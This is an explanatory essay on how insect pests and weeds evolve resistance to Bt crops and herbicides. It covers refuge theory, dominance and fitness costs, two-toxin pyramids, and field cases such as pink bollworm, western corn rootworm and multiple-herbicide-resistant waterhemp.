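Entomologists worked out parts of this reasoning long before Bt crops existed. *Population Biology of Pesticide Resistance* (1986) mentions Davidson and Pollard, who found in 1958 that higher doses of the insecticide lindane would kill insects with one copy of the resistance gene, and MacDonald, who noted a year later that recessive resistance would develop more slowly. *Comparing the refuge strategy for managing the evolution of insect resistance* (Crowder and Carrière, 2009) traces the theory of refuges to Comins, who showed in 1977 that the movement of insects between refuges and treated fields could delay resistance.

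That same year, Georghiou and Charles Taylor published computer simulations in which resistance always evolved eventually, but most slowly when susceptible immigrants diluted the population, when treatment drastically reduced the number of insects, or when susceptible insects reproduced better than resistant ones. Georghiou and Taylor explain in *Factors Influencing the Evolution of Resistance* (1986) that with enough immigrants, recessive resistance can even become rarer. In their example, immigrants without resistance genes make up 1 percent of the breeding adults, and resistance declines if its frequency is below about 0.0025 and spreads if it is above that. If resistance were slightly dominant (*h* = 0.1), immigrants would have to make up almost 30 percent of the adults to stop a rare resistance gene from spreading.

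A refuge alone can't reverse resistance in this way, because its insects interbreed with those outside it and gradually acquire the resistance gene. Georghiou and Taylor describe poultry houses in California that farmers had screened to keep flies out. The flies breeding inside had the highest resistance in the state, probably in part because the screens also kept out susceptible mates.

Georghiou and Taylor had also suggested leaving part of a pest population untreated. They cite an experiment on houseflies that already had some resistance. After a single application of permethrin, a long-lasting insecticide that reached nearly all the flies, the population became highly resistant within three weeks. Spraying every two weeks with a related insecticide that killed only the adults present at the time produced no such increase in resistance. Immature flies escaped each spraying and later joined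 the breeding population, so they acted as a refuge.

As late as 1986, *Population Biology of Pesticide Resistance* reported no known case of a high-dose program adopted purely on the basis of population genetics. Bt cotton went on sale about ten years later with a plan for high doses and refuges, and in 1998 Fred Gould reviewed the case for combining the two in Bt crops.

### Without mating

Gould explains in *Sustaining the Efficacy of Bt Toxins* that a refuge slows resistance in two ways. It reduces the advantage of resistant insects by letting some susceptible ones survive, and it provides susceptible mates for the resistant ones. In his example, fully resistant insects do 100 times as well as susceptible ones on the Bt crop, but only about nine times as well overall when there is a 10 percent refuge.

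In a clonal population, where offspring are copies of a single parent, only the reduced advantage remains. All the resistant individuals survive, while the susceptible ones survive only in the refuge. Each generation therefore multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible individuals by 1/*f*:

*R*ₜ/*S*ₜ = (*R*₀/*S*₀) × (1/*f*)ᵗ,

where *R* and *S* are the numbers of resistant and susceptible individuals and *t* is the number of generations. With a 20 percent refuge, the ratio rises fivefold per generation. If one individual in 1,000 is resistant at the start, resistant individuals are in the majority after five generations.

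The clonal population in this comparison started with a larger share of fully resistant individuals. In the mating population, one gene copy in 1,000 was resistant, so only one insect in a million was fully resistant. But a clonal population that starts with one resistant individual in a million still needs only nine generations. The offspring of a resistant individual are also fully resistant, however many susceptible neighbors they have.

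Crowder and Carrière compared reproduction with and without mating in a similar model, counting the generations until half of all individuals were resistant. With recessive resistance, a starting gene frequency of 0.001 and a 10 percent refuge, this took 118 generations with mating and 6 without. With a 50 percent refuge, it took more than 1,000 generations with mating and 20 without. But when one copy of the resistance gene gave half as much protection as two, it took only 5 generations with mating and 6 without, given a 10 percent refuge. Mating therefore gives a large delay only if resistance is recessive.

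Mites, thrips and whiteflies do mate, but their males have only one copy of each gene. A male with the resistance gene has no susceptible copy alongside it, so he survives on the crop. In the model with the 10 percent refuge and recessive resistance, such pests became resistant in 7 generations, almost as fast as clonal ones.

Bacteria and cancer cells don't mate either, so sparing susceptible cells can slow resistance only through competition. Bacteria can pass resistance plasmids to each other, but this doesn't dilute resistance, because the donor normally keeps a copy and the recipient becomes resistant.

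### What a long delay requires

The table lists the conditions for a long delay and what happens when each one fails. The numbers come from the same one-gene model, in which resistance takes 258 generations to reach one half if all the conditions hold.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Resistance genes are rare | Starting from a frequency of 0.01 instead of 0.001, resistance reaches one half in 30 generations |
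| One resistance copy gives little protection | With *h* = 0.1, it reaches one half in 17 generations |
| Crop survivors mate with refuge insects | Resistant insects mate with each other and have fully resistant offspring |
| The refuge is large enough | With a 5 percent refuge, resistance reaches one half in 59 generations |

Gould cites a rule of thumb from an appendix to a 1998 EPA report that a refuge should produce at least 500 insects for every resistant insect from the crop. The area needed depends on the dose. If the crop kills nearly every insect, a fairly small refuge may be enough.

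The refuge also has to be close enough for its insects to reach the crop survivors before they mate. Even so, less movement between fields can make the crop last longer. Ives and Andow (2002), in *Evolution of resistance to Bt crops*, modeled the European corn borer, a moth whose larvae damage corn. Reducing movement in the model increased the time before the crop failed by as much as a hundredfold, while the average number of pests less than doubled.

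Reduced movement made resistant insects more likely to mate with each other, but other effects outweighed this. Fewer females left the refuge to lay eggs on the Bt crop, where their susceptible offspring would have died. Resistant males that stayed in the crop also found few females there and had to compete for them with the many males that still arrived from the refuge. Encouraging moths to leave the field where they grew up could therefore speed up resistance.

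A larger refuge isn't always better either. In the model from *Is a larger refuge always better?* (Takahashi, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2017), enlarging the refuge always slowed resistance if *h*, the dominance of resistance, was above 0.05. When resistance was more recessive than that, enlarging a small refuge could speed it up. The insects that restock the crop come mainly from the refuge, so resistance spreads when survivors from the crop carry their genes into the refuge. A very small refuge receives few of these survivors. Even so, when resistance was fully recessive, the delay was over 100 generations in nearly every case tested.

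Researchers also disagree about spraying refuges with ordinary insecticides. Gould warns that each spraying makes a refuge less useful, and that more effective sprays do more damage. In the models of Ives and Andow and of Takahashi and colleagues, spraying makes little difference as long as the refuge still supports a healthy susceptible population, because refuge insects still vastly outnumber those that survive on the crop. This result depends on the crop killing nearly all susceptible insects. Even without spraying, a refuge can be too small to sustain its population. When Ives and Andow assumed that females laid only ten eggs, the susceptible insects died out if the refuge covered less than 10 percent of the fields, and resistance evolved rapidly.

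### When resistance has a cost

If no insects immigrate and resistant insects survive and reproduce as well as susceptible ones on ordinary plants, a refuge can only delay resistance. If resistant insects do worse on those plants, a refuge can also reverse the spread of resistance, even in a clonal population.

Let *c* be the share of fitness that fully resistant individuals lose in the refuge. Their overall fitness is then *f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*), or 1 − *fc*, while that of susceptible individuals is still *f*. Resistance declines if 1 − *fc* is less than *f*, which means that

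*f* > 1/(1 + *c*).

Crowder and Carrière show that this condition applies with or without mating, provided that both resistance and its fitness cost are recessive. To meet it, the refuge would have to cover more than 77 percent of the area if the fitness cost were 30 percent, and more than half even if resistance were fatal in the refuge.

With mating, a much smaller refuge is enough if resistance also reduces the fitness of insects with one resistance copy. In the example with five million larvae, a 10 percent reduction would remove about 200 of the 2,000 resistance copies carried by single-copy insects in the refuge, while the four crop survivors would contribute only eight copies. With a 20 percent refuge, resistance would decline from any starting frequency below about 2.4 percent. *Type of fitness cost influences the rate of evolution of resistance* (2016) likewise found in simulations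 that recessive resistance evolved much more slowly if insects with one copy lost as much fertility as those with two. This doesn't help against a clonal pest, because every resistant individual with reduced fitness also gets the full benefit of resistance on the crop.

Costs of this kind seem to be uncommon in Bt-resistant insects. Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, reviewed 66 studies and found that costs were generally recessive. The average cost for fully resistant insects was 14 percent in pests that had evolved enough resistance in the field to reduce a crop's effectiveness, and 30 percent in pests that had not. The comparison is weak because the difference was only marginally significant, and only after Carrière and Tabashnik excluded the sugarcane borer, whose costs they think earlier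 studies had underestimated.

Even resistant insects often survive worse on a Bt crop than on ordinary plants, which makes resistance easier to reverse. In 24 of the studies, resistant insects' survival on the Bt crop averaged 43 percent of their survival on ordinary plants in pests without such field resistance, and 76 percent in pests with it. By the same arithmetic as before, if resistance lowered fitness by 30 percent on all plants and relative survival on the crop was 43 percent, resistant insects would become less common wherever the refuge covered slightly more than half the area. If resistance lowered fitness by 14 percent and relative survival was 76 percent, the refuge would have to cover more than 82 percent of the area.

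Refuges can work even when resistance is neither rare nor recessive, if they are very large and resistance makes insects less fit where there is no toxin. In *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023) credit this combination with stopping the spread of one such mutation in northern China.

Once resistance is common, a recessive disadvantage removes it much faster from a clonal population than from one that mates. Suppose that half of all individuals are resistant, farmers stop growing the Bt crop, and resistant individuals then leave 30 percent fewer offspring than susceptible ones. In a clonal population, the ratio of resistant to susceptible individuals falls by 30 percent per generation, so only one in a million individuals is resistant after 39 generations. With mating, this takes more than 3,000 generations, because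 as the resistance gene becomes rare, nearly all the remaining copies are in insects with only one copy, which don't have the disadvantage.

The fitness disadvantage of resistance can also shrink as other genes evolve to compensate. Georghiou and Taylor describe a laboratory experiment that repeatedly started and stopped selecting insects for resistance. After several rounds, resistance evolved much faster and was more stable than at first, almost certainly because of such compensating genes.

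### Recombination when resistance needs several genes

Mating also reshuffles genes, a process called recombination. If insects need more than one resistance gene to survive, recombination can separate those genes or bring them together.

Some Bt crops make two toxins that kill the same pest. Carrière, Fabrick and Tabashnik explain in *Can pyramids and seed mixtures delay resistance to Bt crops?* that if resistance to each toxin is recessive and requires a different gene, only insects with two resistance copies of both genes survive. If the resistance copies of each gene have a frequency of 0.001 and there is no association between the two genes, one insect in a trillion can survive. When such an insect mates with a susceptible one, their offspring carry one resistance copy of each gene. If the genes are on different chromosomes, only a quarter of these offspring's eggs or sperm contain both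 resistance copies, half contain one and a quarter contain neither. Without recombination, half would contain both.

Mating can also bring resistance genes together. When an insect resistant only to toxin A mates with one resistant only to toxin B, a quarter of their offspring's eggs or sperm contain both genes. In a clonal population, genes can't combine this way, so one lineage has to acquire both mutations itself.

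Whether recombination breaks up or assembles resistance depends on how often the genes already occur together. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of eggs and sperm that carry resistance to toxins A and B, and *x* the share that carry both. If the genes were unrelated, *x* would equal *ab*. The difference is

*D* = *x* − *ab*.

With random mating and no selection, recombination halves *D* each generation for genes on different chromosomes and reduces it more slowly for genes close together on the same chromosome. Recombination separates genes that occur together more often than chance predicts and combines those that occur together less often.

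For example, suppose that each resistance gene is in 10 percent of eggs and sperm, but no egg or sperm contains both. After one generation, 0.5 percent contain both, and the share then rises toward 1 percent. If each gene is in only 0.1 percent, the share with both rises only toward one in a million. Recombination therefore produces resistance to both toxins most effectively when resistance to each is already common. According to Carrière and colleagues, growing single-toxin crops alongside two-toxin ones creates this risk, because the single-toxin crops select for resistance to one toxin at a time.

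When resistance depends on many genes with small effects, it can evolve more slowly in clonal populations than in sexual ones, the reverse of the result for a single recessive gene. *Delaying quantitative resistance to pesticides and antibiotics* (2022) reports a large difference in a model where the population starts with no genetic variation and far from full resistance.

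## How refuges and two-toxin crops fared in the field

Farmers began planting Bt crops in 1996. In 1997, experts using models predicted resistance in as few as three years, according to Tabashnik in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*. Many crops stayed effective longer. In 26 cases, pests became resistant after an average of 6.5 years, according to McCulloch and Gassmann (2024) in *Applying a computer model to evaluate the evolution of resistance*. In another 30 cases, pests were still susceptible after 2 to 24 years.

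### The record after 25 years

*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023) brings together monitoring data on 24 pest species. It sorts 73 cases into three groups, where a case is the response of one species in one country to one Bt toxin. In 26 cases there was practical resistance, which means that more than half the insects in some population were resistant and the crop worked less well in the field. In 17 cases, classed as early warnings, insects had become genetically less susceptible but nobody had reported that the crop was failing. In the other 30, susceptibility had not fallen.

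Cases of practical resistance to Bt crops rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. By August 2024, Tabashnik had counted 30 among 80 cases, and Tabashnik and Carrière (2025) reported at least 31 in *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*.

These counts are not a failure rate. One pest can account for several cases, since a change that protects it against one toxin may also protect it against related ones. In some of the 30 susceptible cases, resistance may not have had time to evolve. *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops* also notes that some cases rest mainly on laboratory tests, while others include evidence of crop damage as well.

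The 2023 review lists six conditions that should help keep pests susceptible: abundant refuges, recessive resistance, rare resistance genes, fitness costs, incomplete resistance (resistant insects still do worse on the Bt crop than on ordinary plants) and, for crops with several toxins, redundant killing. The field data on recessive resistance fit the theory. Carrière and Tabashnik cite a review of single-toxin crops in which resistance was recessive in six of nine cases where resistant insects stayed below 1 percent of the population. It was not recessive in five cases of practical resistance.

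Nobody assigned toxins and refuges to countries at random. Pests that differ in how dominant their resistance is also usually differ in many other ways, so comparisons within one species are more informative.

### Pink bollworm in three countries

The pink bollworm is a moth whose larvae bore into cotton bolls. It eats little besides cotton, so its refuges have to be ordinary cotton. In Arizona, Bt cotton killed nearly all susceptible larvae and resistance was fully recessive, according to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* reports that ordinary cotton made up more than 25 percent of the state's cotton area every year from 1996 to 2005. The insects stayed susceptible in the field, although researchers had produced resistant strains in the laboratory.

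In 2006 an eradication program began releasing sterile moths over Arizona's cotton, and by 2014 it had released 11.4 billion. A resistant moth that survived on Bt cotton would then most likely mate with a sterile one and leave no offspring. Sterile moths replaced the refuge as a source of mates, so the share of ordinary cotton could fall to about 7 percent. Between 2010 and 2018 inspectors found no larvae in 86,413 bolls of ordinary cotton, and the US Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated. The American success is therefore evidence for refuges only in its first ten years, before the releases began.

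In India, where refuges were scarce, the pink bollworm became resistant to both toxins in two-toxin cotton in less than ten years. Farmers there now need other measures, such as shortening the cotton season and destroying crop residues, according to *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (2019).

India and Arizona differ in more than their refuges, so China is a useful third case. Resistance there rose slightly while refuges were scarce and fell again when they became more abundant. *Managing Practical Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bt Cotton in China* describes the new refuges as seed mixtures, with Bt and ordinary cotton growing in the same field. Comparing one country over time avoids many of the differences between countries, though other things may have changed in the same years.

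### European corn borer and the Canadian exception

Bt corn meets nearly all the conditions for a long delay in resistance in the European corn borer. Every Bt toxin used against it reaches a high dose, resistance to the toxin Cry1Ab appears to be recessive and was very rare at the start, and the moths fly far enough to find mates from a refuge. For two decades nobody reported practical resistance.

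Then, in 2018, researchers began finding resistance in Canada. Sappington reports practical resistance to the toxin Cry1Fa at several places in Nova Scotia, Quebec and Manitoba, and early warnings of resistance to the three other toxins available against this pest. He attributes the first outbreak, in Nova Scotia, to several circumstances. Cornfields there are small and isolated by forests and hills, so few susceptible moths arrive from elsewhere. Farmers also seem to have planted single-toxin corn, sometimes without the required refuge. And resistance to Cry1Fa was not especially rare to begin with. Manitoba is so far away that resistance probably evolved there separately.

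A high dose did not protect the crop where other conditions were not met. The Canadian cases also show a weakness in the global record, since a finding of "no decrease" covers only the places that were monitored. American monitoring of this pest had concentrated on three regions of the Corn Belt, where researchers expected selection to be strongest, and nobody had been monitoring Canada's Maritime Provinces.

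### A dominant resistance in northern China

The cotton bollworm *Helicoverpa armigera* in northern China is the hardest case for the theory. Millions of small farmers there have grown cotton that produces a single toxin, Cry1Ac, since 1997. One mutation, T92C, protects the bollworm against the toxin, and a single copy gives most of the protection of two (its dominance, *h*, is about 0.79 on cotton).

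Guan and colleagues tested over 140,000 insects from six provinces. The frequency of T92C rose from 0.001 in 2006 to 0.10 in 2016, and they had expected it to keep rising quickly. Four years later it was still 0.10. The share of larvae that survived a test dose rose from 7.6 percent to 9.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The refuge grew over the same period. The bollworm also feeds on corn and other crops, none of which made Bt toxins. Weighted by how many bollworms each crop produces, the refuge averaged 66 percent of the habitat from 2007 to 2015 and 85 percent from 2016 to 2019. This growth was unplanned and came from farmers cutting the area of cotton by 78 percent between 2010 and 2019, as the crop became less profitable.

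Guan and colleagues then simulated the mutation's spread from 2006. Its frequency passed 0.75 by 2007 without any refuge, and by 2009 with only ordinary cotton as a refuge. When the simulation included the other host plants, the frequency reached 0.13 in 2020, close to what the team had observed.

The one-gene arithmetic for refuges explains how this can happen. Insects with two copies of T92C are 36 percent less fit on ordinary plants, and only about half as fit on Bt cotton as they are on ordinary plants. Insects with one copy have no such disadvantage on ordinary plants. While the mutation is rare, nearly all copies are in single-copy insects, so it spreads. If Bt cotton kills every fully susceptible insect, the mutation's frequency rises by about 13 percent per generation with a 66 percent refuge and 4 percent with an 85 percent refuge. As the mutation becomes more common, more copies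 end up in two-copy insects, which do badly. Gains and losses would balance at a frequency of about 0.11 with the larger refuge and about 0.28 with the smaller one.

A refuge can work even when resistance isn't recessive, but it has to be large. With a 20 percent refuge, the T92C mutation would roughly double in frequency every generation while rare. The large refuge kept the mutation from becoming more common but didn't eliminate it, and it worked partly because the mutation makes pests less fit when they aren't exposed to the toxin, which isn't true of resistance in many pests.

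The study has no control region where refuges stayed the same. Guan and colleagues checked whether insecticide could explain the result, but spraying against the bollworm had increased on the other crops and decreased on cotton, the opposite of what would explain it. An earlier study provides more direct support. It used carbon isotopes in moths trapped in Bt cotton to show that 40 to 57 percent had fed on corn or similar plants as larvae. However, four years is a short time, and T92C was still becoming more common among the resistant insects. If China introduces Bt corn widely, much of the refuge will disappear.

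### Two toxins in one plant

A pyramid is a Bt crop that makes two or more toxins active against the same pest. Each toxin alone kills nearly all susceptible insects, so an insect that resists one toxin dies from the other, an effect called redundant killing.

Suppose that each toxin leaves one susceptible insect in 10,000 alive, and that refuges cover 5 percent of the area. An insect that fully resists toxin A still has only a one in 10,000 chance of surviving on the crop, because of toxin B. Counting the refuge, its chance of survival is 0.2 percent higher than an ordinary insect's, so resistance to A spreads very slowly.

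The advantage depends on resistance to each toxin being rare. If the frequency of a recessive allele for resistance to toxin A rises from 0.001 to 0.5 while the frequency of one for toxin B stays at 0.001, the share of insects that resist both toxins rises from one in a trillion to one in four million.

Single-toxin crops nearby can cause this, because an insect that resists only toxin A dies on a two-toxin crop but thrives on a crop that makes only A. A field of single-toxin cotton has the same effect as a region of the body that only one drug reaches.

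### Corn earworm in America, bollworms in Australia

The American corn earworm (*Helicoverpa zea*, also called a bollworm) and its Australian relatives were exposed to the same two toxins in cotton under very different rules. Cry1Ac was not a high dose against any of them.

| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pest | *H. armigera* and *H. punctigera* | *H. zea* |
| Years of Cry1Ac-only cotton | 1996–2003 | 1996–2010 |
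| Minimum refuge for that cotton | 70% | 4% |
| Years when it grew alongside two-toxin cotton | None | 2003–2010 |
| Other Bt crops in the area | None | Corn |
| Outcome for the two toxins | Still susceptible | Resistant to both |

American researchers had found earworms resistant to Cry1Ac by 2002, a year before two-toxin cotton arrived. Weak cross-resistance between the toxins may have helped the insects overcome the second one.

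Both countries later added a third toxin, Vip3Aa. In Australia, the first two still worked when it was added. Tabashnik describes three-toxin cotton in the United States as a one-toxin product against many earworm populations, and early warnings of resistance to Vip3Aa have already appeared there.

The comparison fits the theory well, but it can't show which difference mattered most, because Australia had larger refuges, no overlap with single-toxin cotton, no Bt corn and different pest species.

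### Western corn rootworm

Bt corn met almost none of the conditions for slowing resistance in the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat corn roots. McCulloch and Gassmann averaged results from field studies and found that 10.4 percent of susceptible larvae survived the toxin Cry3Bb1 and 11.8 percent survived a second toxin, Gpp34/Tpp35Ab1. A high dose would leave about one in 10,000 alive. Resistance was partly dominant (*h* about 0.37) and had a fitness cost of around 5 percent. The starting frequency of resistance genes was estimated at 0.05 to 0.20, at least 50 times the usual assumption.

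Most adult beetles also travel only about 40 meters a day, and females often mate near the plant where they emerged (Gassmann 2021, *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*). A refuge in a separate block therefore supplies few mates to the survivors in the Bt corn.

Cry3Bb1 corn went on sale in 2003, and six years later farmers in Iowa saw severe root damage. *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues, 2011) reported that the damaged fields had been planted with this corn for at least three years in a row, and that resistance was higher where farmers had grown it longer. The insects also turned out to resist two related toxins.

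Seed companies responded with a pyramid of Cry3Bb1 and Gpp34/Tpp35Ab1, although resistance to Cry3Bb1 was already present. The table is based on the survival figures above, a 5 percent refuge, and McCulloch and Gassmann's assumptions that the toxins kill independently and that all fully resistant insects survive.

| Rootworm larvae | Survive on the pyramid | Survive overall, with the refuge |
|---|---|---|
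| Susceptible to both toxins | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Resistant to Cry3Bb1 only | 11.8% | 16.2% |
| Resistant to Gpp34/Tpp35Ab1 only | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| Resistant to both | 100% | 100% |

Even in a new pyramid, resistance to one toxin raises survival about two and a half times, because the other toxin leaves many larvae alive. Once all the insects resist Cry3Bb1, the pyramid is effectively a single-toxin crop, and resistance to the second toxin raises survival from 16.2 to 100 percent, about sixfold.

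McCulloch and Gassmann's full model gives the same result. When the frequency of Cry3Bb1 resistance started at 0.8, the pyramid lasted about as long as corn with only the second toxin. With the current minimum refuge of 5 percent, the pyramid would probably last five years or less even without earlier resistance. Resistance to one toxin does the most harm when the other toxin is weak. In another model, which they cite as a contrast, a pyramid of two high-dose toxins still succeeded even though resistance to one was no longer rare.

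Western corn rootworm evolved resistance to the two toxins one after the other. Gassmann, Brenizer and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential evolution of resistance by western corn rootworm to multiple Bacillus thuringiensis*, combined tests of rootworms from heavily damaged fields, so their figures describe the worst places rather than the average farm. Survival on Cry3Bb1 corn, relative to ordinary corn, rose by about 14 percentage points a year between 2009 and 2012. Survival on the second toxin rose by about 9 points a year between 2013 and 2020. *Too much of a good thing* (2025) used broader evidence, from twelve years of field trials and farm surveys in ten Corn Belt states, and found that Bt corn protected roots less well as farmers planted more of it.

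In 2022 companies added RNA interference, which switches off a gene the rootworm needs. Tabashnik and Carrière analyzed 998 measurements from 12 field studies and found more root damage and more adult beetles on the new pyramids where rootworms already resisted the Bt toxins. They found no sign of strong cross-resistance between those toxins and RNA interference. But RNA interference kills more slowly than Bt, and it reduces the number of adults more effectively than it prevents root damage. It was "never meant to stand on its own", Tabashnik said in Technology Networks' *Cornworms Are Becoming Resistant to Pest Control*. In many fields, the Bt toxins that should have supported it had already lost much of their effectiveness by the time it went on sale.

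## Weeds that resist many herbicides

Weeds have become resistant in much the same way as the western corn rootworm: farmers began using new herbicides after resistance to the older ones was already common. Many of the crops involved are herbicide-tolerant, meaning they carry a gene that lets them survive a particular herbicide. Unlike Bt crops, they make no toxin, so the farmer sprays the growing crop to kill only the weeds.

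### One herbicide on most of the crop

Glyphosate, sold as Roundup, blocks EPSPS, an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids. It kills nearly any plant, so farmers could not spray it over growing soybeans until glyphosate-tolerant varieties went on sale in 1996. By then weeds had evolved resistance to many of the herbicides that spare crops, and farmers quickly switched to the tolerant varieties. By 2004 these made up 84 percent of American soybeans, 60 percent of cotton and 20 percent of corn, according to *Multiple modes of convergent adaptation in the spread of glyphosate-resistant Amaranthus tuberculatus*.

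Many farmers then relied on glyphosate alone, which amounted to monotherapy over a very large area. Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed that can cut soybean yields by up to 79 percent, was among the first to cause serious trouble. Researchers confirmed glyphosate resistance in a population from Macon County, Georgia, in 2004 or 2005 (sources differ). *Confirmation of herbicide resistance mutations Trp574Leu, ΔG210, and EPSPS gene amplification* reports that five times the usual dose gave only 46 percent control in Georgia. The Macon County plants had 100 or more copies of the gene for EPSPS, so they made more of the enzyme than glyphosate could block.

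Resistance also spread beyond the fields. *Multiple-Herbicide Resistance Is Widespread in Roadside Palmer Amaranth Populations* (Bagavathiannan and Norsworthy, 2016) reports that only 3 percent of 215 populations tested from eastern Arkansas were fully susceptible to glyphosate. By then, roadsides had few susceptible plants left that could have served as an accidental refuge.

### Waterhemp and Palmer amaranth

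Weed scientists group herbicides by the molecule each one attacks in the plant. Waterhemp, a relative of Palmer amaranth common in the Midwest, has evolved resistance to seven groups. The table gives approximate dates, mostly from *Profile and extent of herbicide resistant waterhemp (Amaranthus tuberculatus) in Minnesota*.

| Herbicide group | Example | Resistance reported in waterhemp |
|---|---|---|
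| ALS inhibitors | Imazethapyr | 1990s |
| Photosystem II inhibitors | Atrazine | 1990s |
| PPO inhibitors | Fomesafen | Early 2000s |
| EPSPS inhibitors | Glyphosate | 2005, with signs of it in 2002 |
| HPPD inhibitors | Mesotrione | By 2012 |
| Synthetic auxins | 2,4-D | 2012 |
| Long-chain fatty acid inhibitors | S-metolachlor | By 2023 |

A single plant can also carry several of these resistances. By January 2014, some waterhemp plants in Illinois resisted four herbicide groups, according to the weed scientist Patrick Tranel (2014, in *Status of Herbicide Resistance in Illinois*). Waterhemp and Palmer amaranth plants are either male or female, so every seed has two parents, and pollen can bring together resistance genes that arose in different plants.

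Palmer amaranth as a species had evolved resistance to eight herbicide groups by 2020. Reports of its resistance to 2,4-D in Kansas and to S-metolachlor appeared in 2019. Single populations of Palmer amaranth and of waterhemp have resisted as many as six groups. *Confirmation of glyphosate resistant waterhemp (Amaranthus tuberculatus) in New York* cites a six-way-resistant waterhemp population from Missouri, reported in 2018. Shyam, Borgato and colleagues (2021), in *Predominance of Metabolic Resistance in a Six-Way-Resistant Palmer Amaranth (Amaranthus palmeri) Population*, described the first Palmer amaranth population with six-way resistance, from a Kansas field that had grown sorghum for over 45 years.

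The *International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database* (Heap, 2026) listed 548 cases of resistance worldwide, in 275 species, on June 10, 2026. A case is one species resisting one group of herbicides, so the total doesn't rise when a known resistance spreads to new farms. Weeds have evolved resistance to 21 of the 31 known groups and to 168 individual herbicides, in 102 crops and 76 countries. In April 2015 the total was 450 cases in 245 species, so scientists have since added about nine cases a year.

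### Crops that tolerate several herbicides

Seed companies responded with stacked crops, which tolerate several herbicides at once. Some soybeans and cotton tolerate dicamba and glyphosate, and others tolerate 2,4-D, glyphosate and glufosinate. Dicamba and 2,4-D are synthetic auxins, which imitate a plant hormone, while glufosinate blocks the enzyme glutamine synthetase.

Spraying two of these herbicides together helps slow resistance only if both still kill the weeds. If a farm has 10 million weed seedlings, and one in a million resists each herbicide independently, the chance that the farm has even one seedling resistant to both is about one in 100,000 when both herbicides are new. But if the farmer adds the second herbicide when 90 percent of the weeds already resist the first, about nine seedlings will resist both. Although the herbicides are now sprayed together, the weeds have been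 exposed to them in sequence, like a patient who receives a second drug only after the first has failed.

Aaron Hager, a weed scientist at the University of Illinois, warned in *Slowing the Evolution of Weed Resistance to Herbicides* (Hager, 2015) that where weeds already resisted glyphosate, switching to crops that tolerate glufosinate, 2,4-D or dicamba would begin selection for resistance to those herbicides. The newer stacked crops were not yet in wide use, but Nebraska waterhemp had already resisted 2,4-D in 2012.

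The Kansas population shows how little a stacked crop can add when weeds already resist some of its herbicides. Shyam and colleagues grew the population's seeds in a greenhouse and sprayed 50 plants with each herbicide at the recommended dose. 2,4-D left 84 percent alive and glyphosate left 28 percent, while glufosinate killed them all. If resistance to 2,4-D and resistance to glyphosate are independent, about 24 percent of plants would survive both. A farmer spraying all three herbicides on a tolerant crop would then rely on glufosinate alone to kill those survivors, which is hidden monotherapy. Survival rates across the whole field may be lower, because the researchers bred the seeds from ten plants that had already survived 2,4-D.

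Glufosinate is not safe from resistance either. Researchers have since confirmed resistance to it in Palmer amaranth from Arkansas.

### Breaking the herbicide down

A weed with target-site resistance has an altered form of the molecule that the herbicide attacks, or makes much more of it, as Palmer amaranth does with EPSPS. This usually protects the weed against only one group of herbicides. In metabolic resistance, the target is unchanged, but enzymes in the plant break down the herbicide before it reaches the target. The main enzymes belong to two large families, cytochrome P450s and glutathione S-transferases, which plants also use to process many other substances.

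One such enzyme can break down herbicides that act on unrelated targets, much as one bacterial pump can expel several antibiotics. *Target-site and non-target-site mechanisms confer multiple herbicide resistance in waterhemp* (Faleco, Werle and colleagues, 2026) cites a P450 in late watergrass, a rice weed, that breaks down 18 herbicides from at least seven groups.

Metabolic resistance can therefore protect a weed against herbicides it has never been exposed to. Faleco and colleagues studied waterhemp from a Wisconsin field in an area where the state prohibits atrazine. The farm had no record of using atrazine and had used 2,4-D only in the fall, against other weeds. The waterhemp was resistant to both, as well as to glyphosate, fomesafen and mesotrione.

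To find out how, the team treated some plants with malathion, an insecticide that also blocks P450s. Malathion reduced the atrazine needed to halve the plants' growth from about 426 grams per hectare to about 135. In ordinary waterhemp the dose fell much less, from 153 grams to 105, so P450s probably account for much of the resistance. Faleco and colleagues think other herbicides may have selected for these enzymes. The field's spray history doesn't rule out that pollen or seeds brought the resistance in from elsewhere.

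The Kansas plants, too, resisted some herbicides that had not been used repeatedly in their field. Most of their resistance appeared to be metabolic, but the glyphosate survivors had 20 to 88 copies of the EPSPS gene. One population can therefore combine broad metabolic resistance with a specific defense against glyphosate, which the metabolic enzymes don't break down.

### Mixing and rotating in Illinois

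Farmers have long been advised to use different herbicides in different years or to mix several in one tank. *Managing the evolution of herbicide resistance* (2016), by Jeff Evans, Tranel, Hager and Adam Davis, compared the two practices using over 500 site-years of spray records from 105 fields in central Illinois. About half the fields had glyphosate-resistant waterhemp. The team looked for the best predictors of resistance among 66 variables, which included the farmer's choices and features of the soil, landscape and weeds.

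Farmers' choices were the best predictors of resistance. Resistance was most common where farmers had used glyphosate in more than three-quarters of the seasons, used few herbicide groups each year, and changed groups annually. It was less common where they mixed herbicides. According to Hager, fields that received an average of 2.5 groups per spraying were 83 times less likely to develop glyphosate-resistant waterhemp within four to six years than fields that received an average of 1.5.

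A ratio that large from only 105 fields is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The study was also observational, so it can't establish that rotation caused resistance. Some farmers may have started changing herbicides because glyphosate was already failing.

A field experiment by Hugh Beckie and Xavier Reboud, published in 2009, avoids that problem. Using a herbicide alone once in four years raised the production of resistant weed seeds nearly eightfold, according to Potato Grower's *Is More Really More* (2016). Using it every year, but always with another effective herbicide, left resistant weeds statistically no more common than never using it. Tranel's summary, in AHRI's *Keith Richards, not Jimi Hendrix*, is that "rotating herbicides buys you time, mixing buys you shots". With rotation, a herbicide selects for resistance less often, while mixing it with another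 effective herbicide lets farmers use it more times before it fails.

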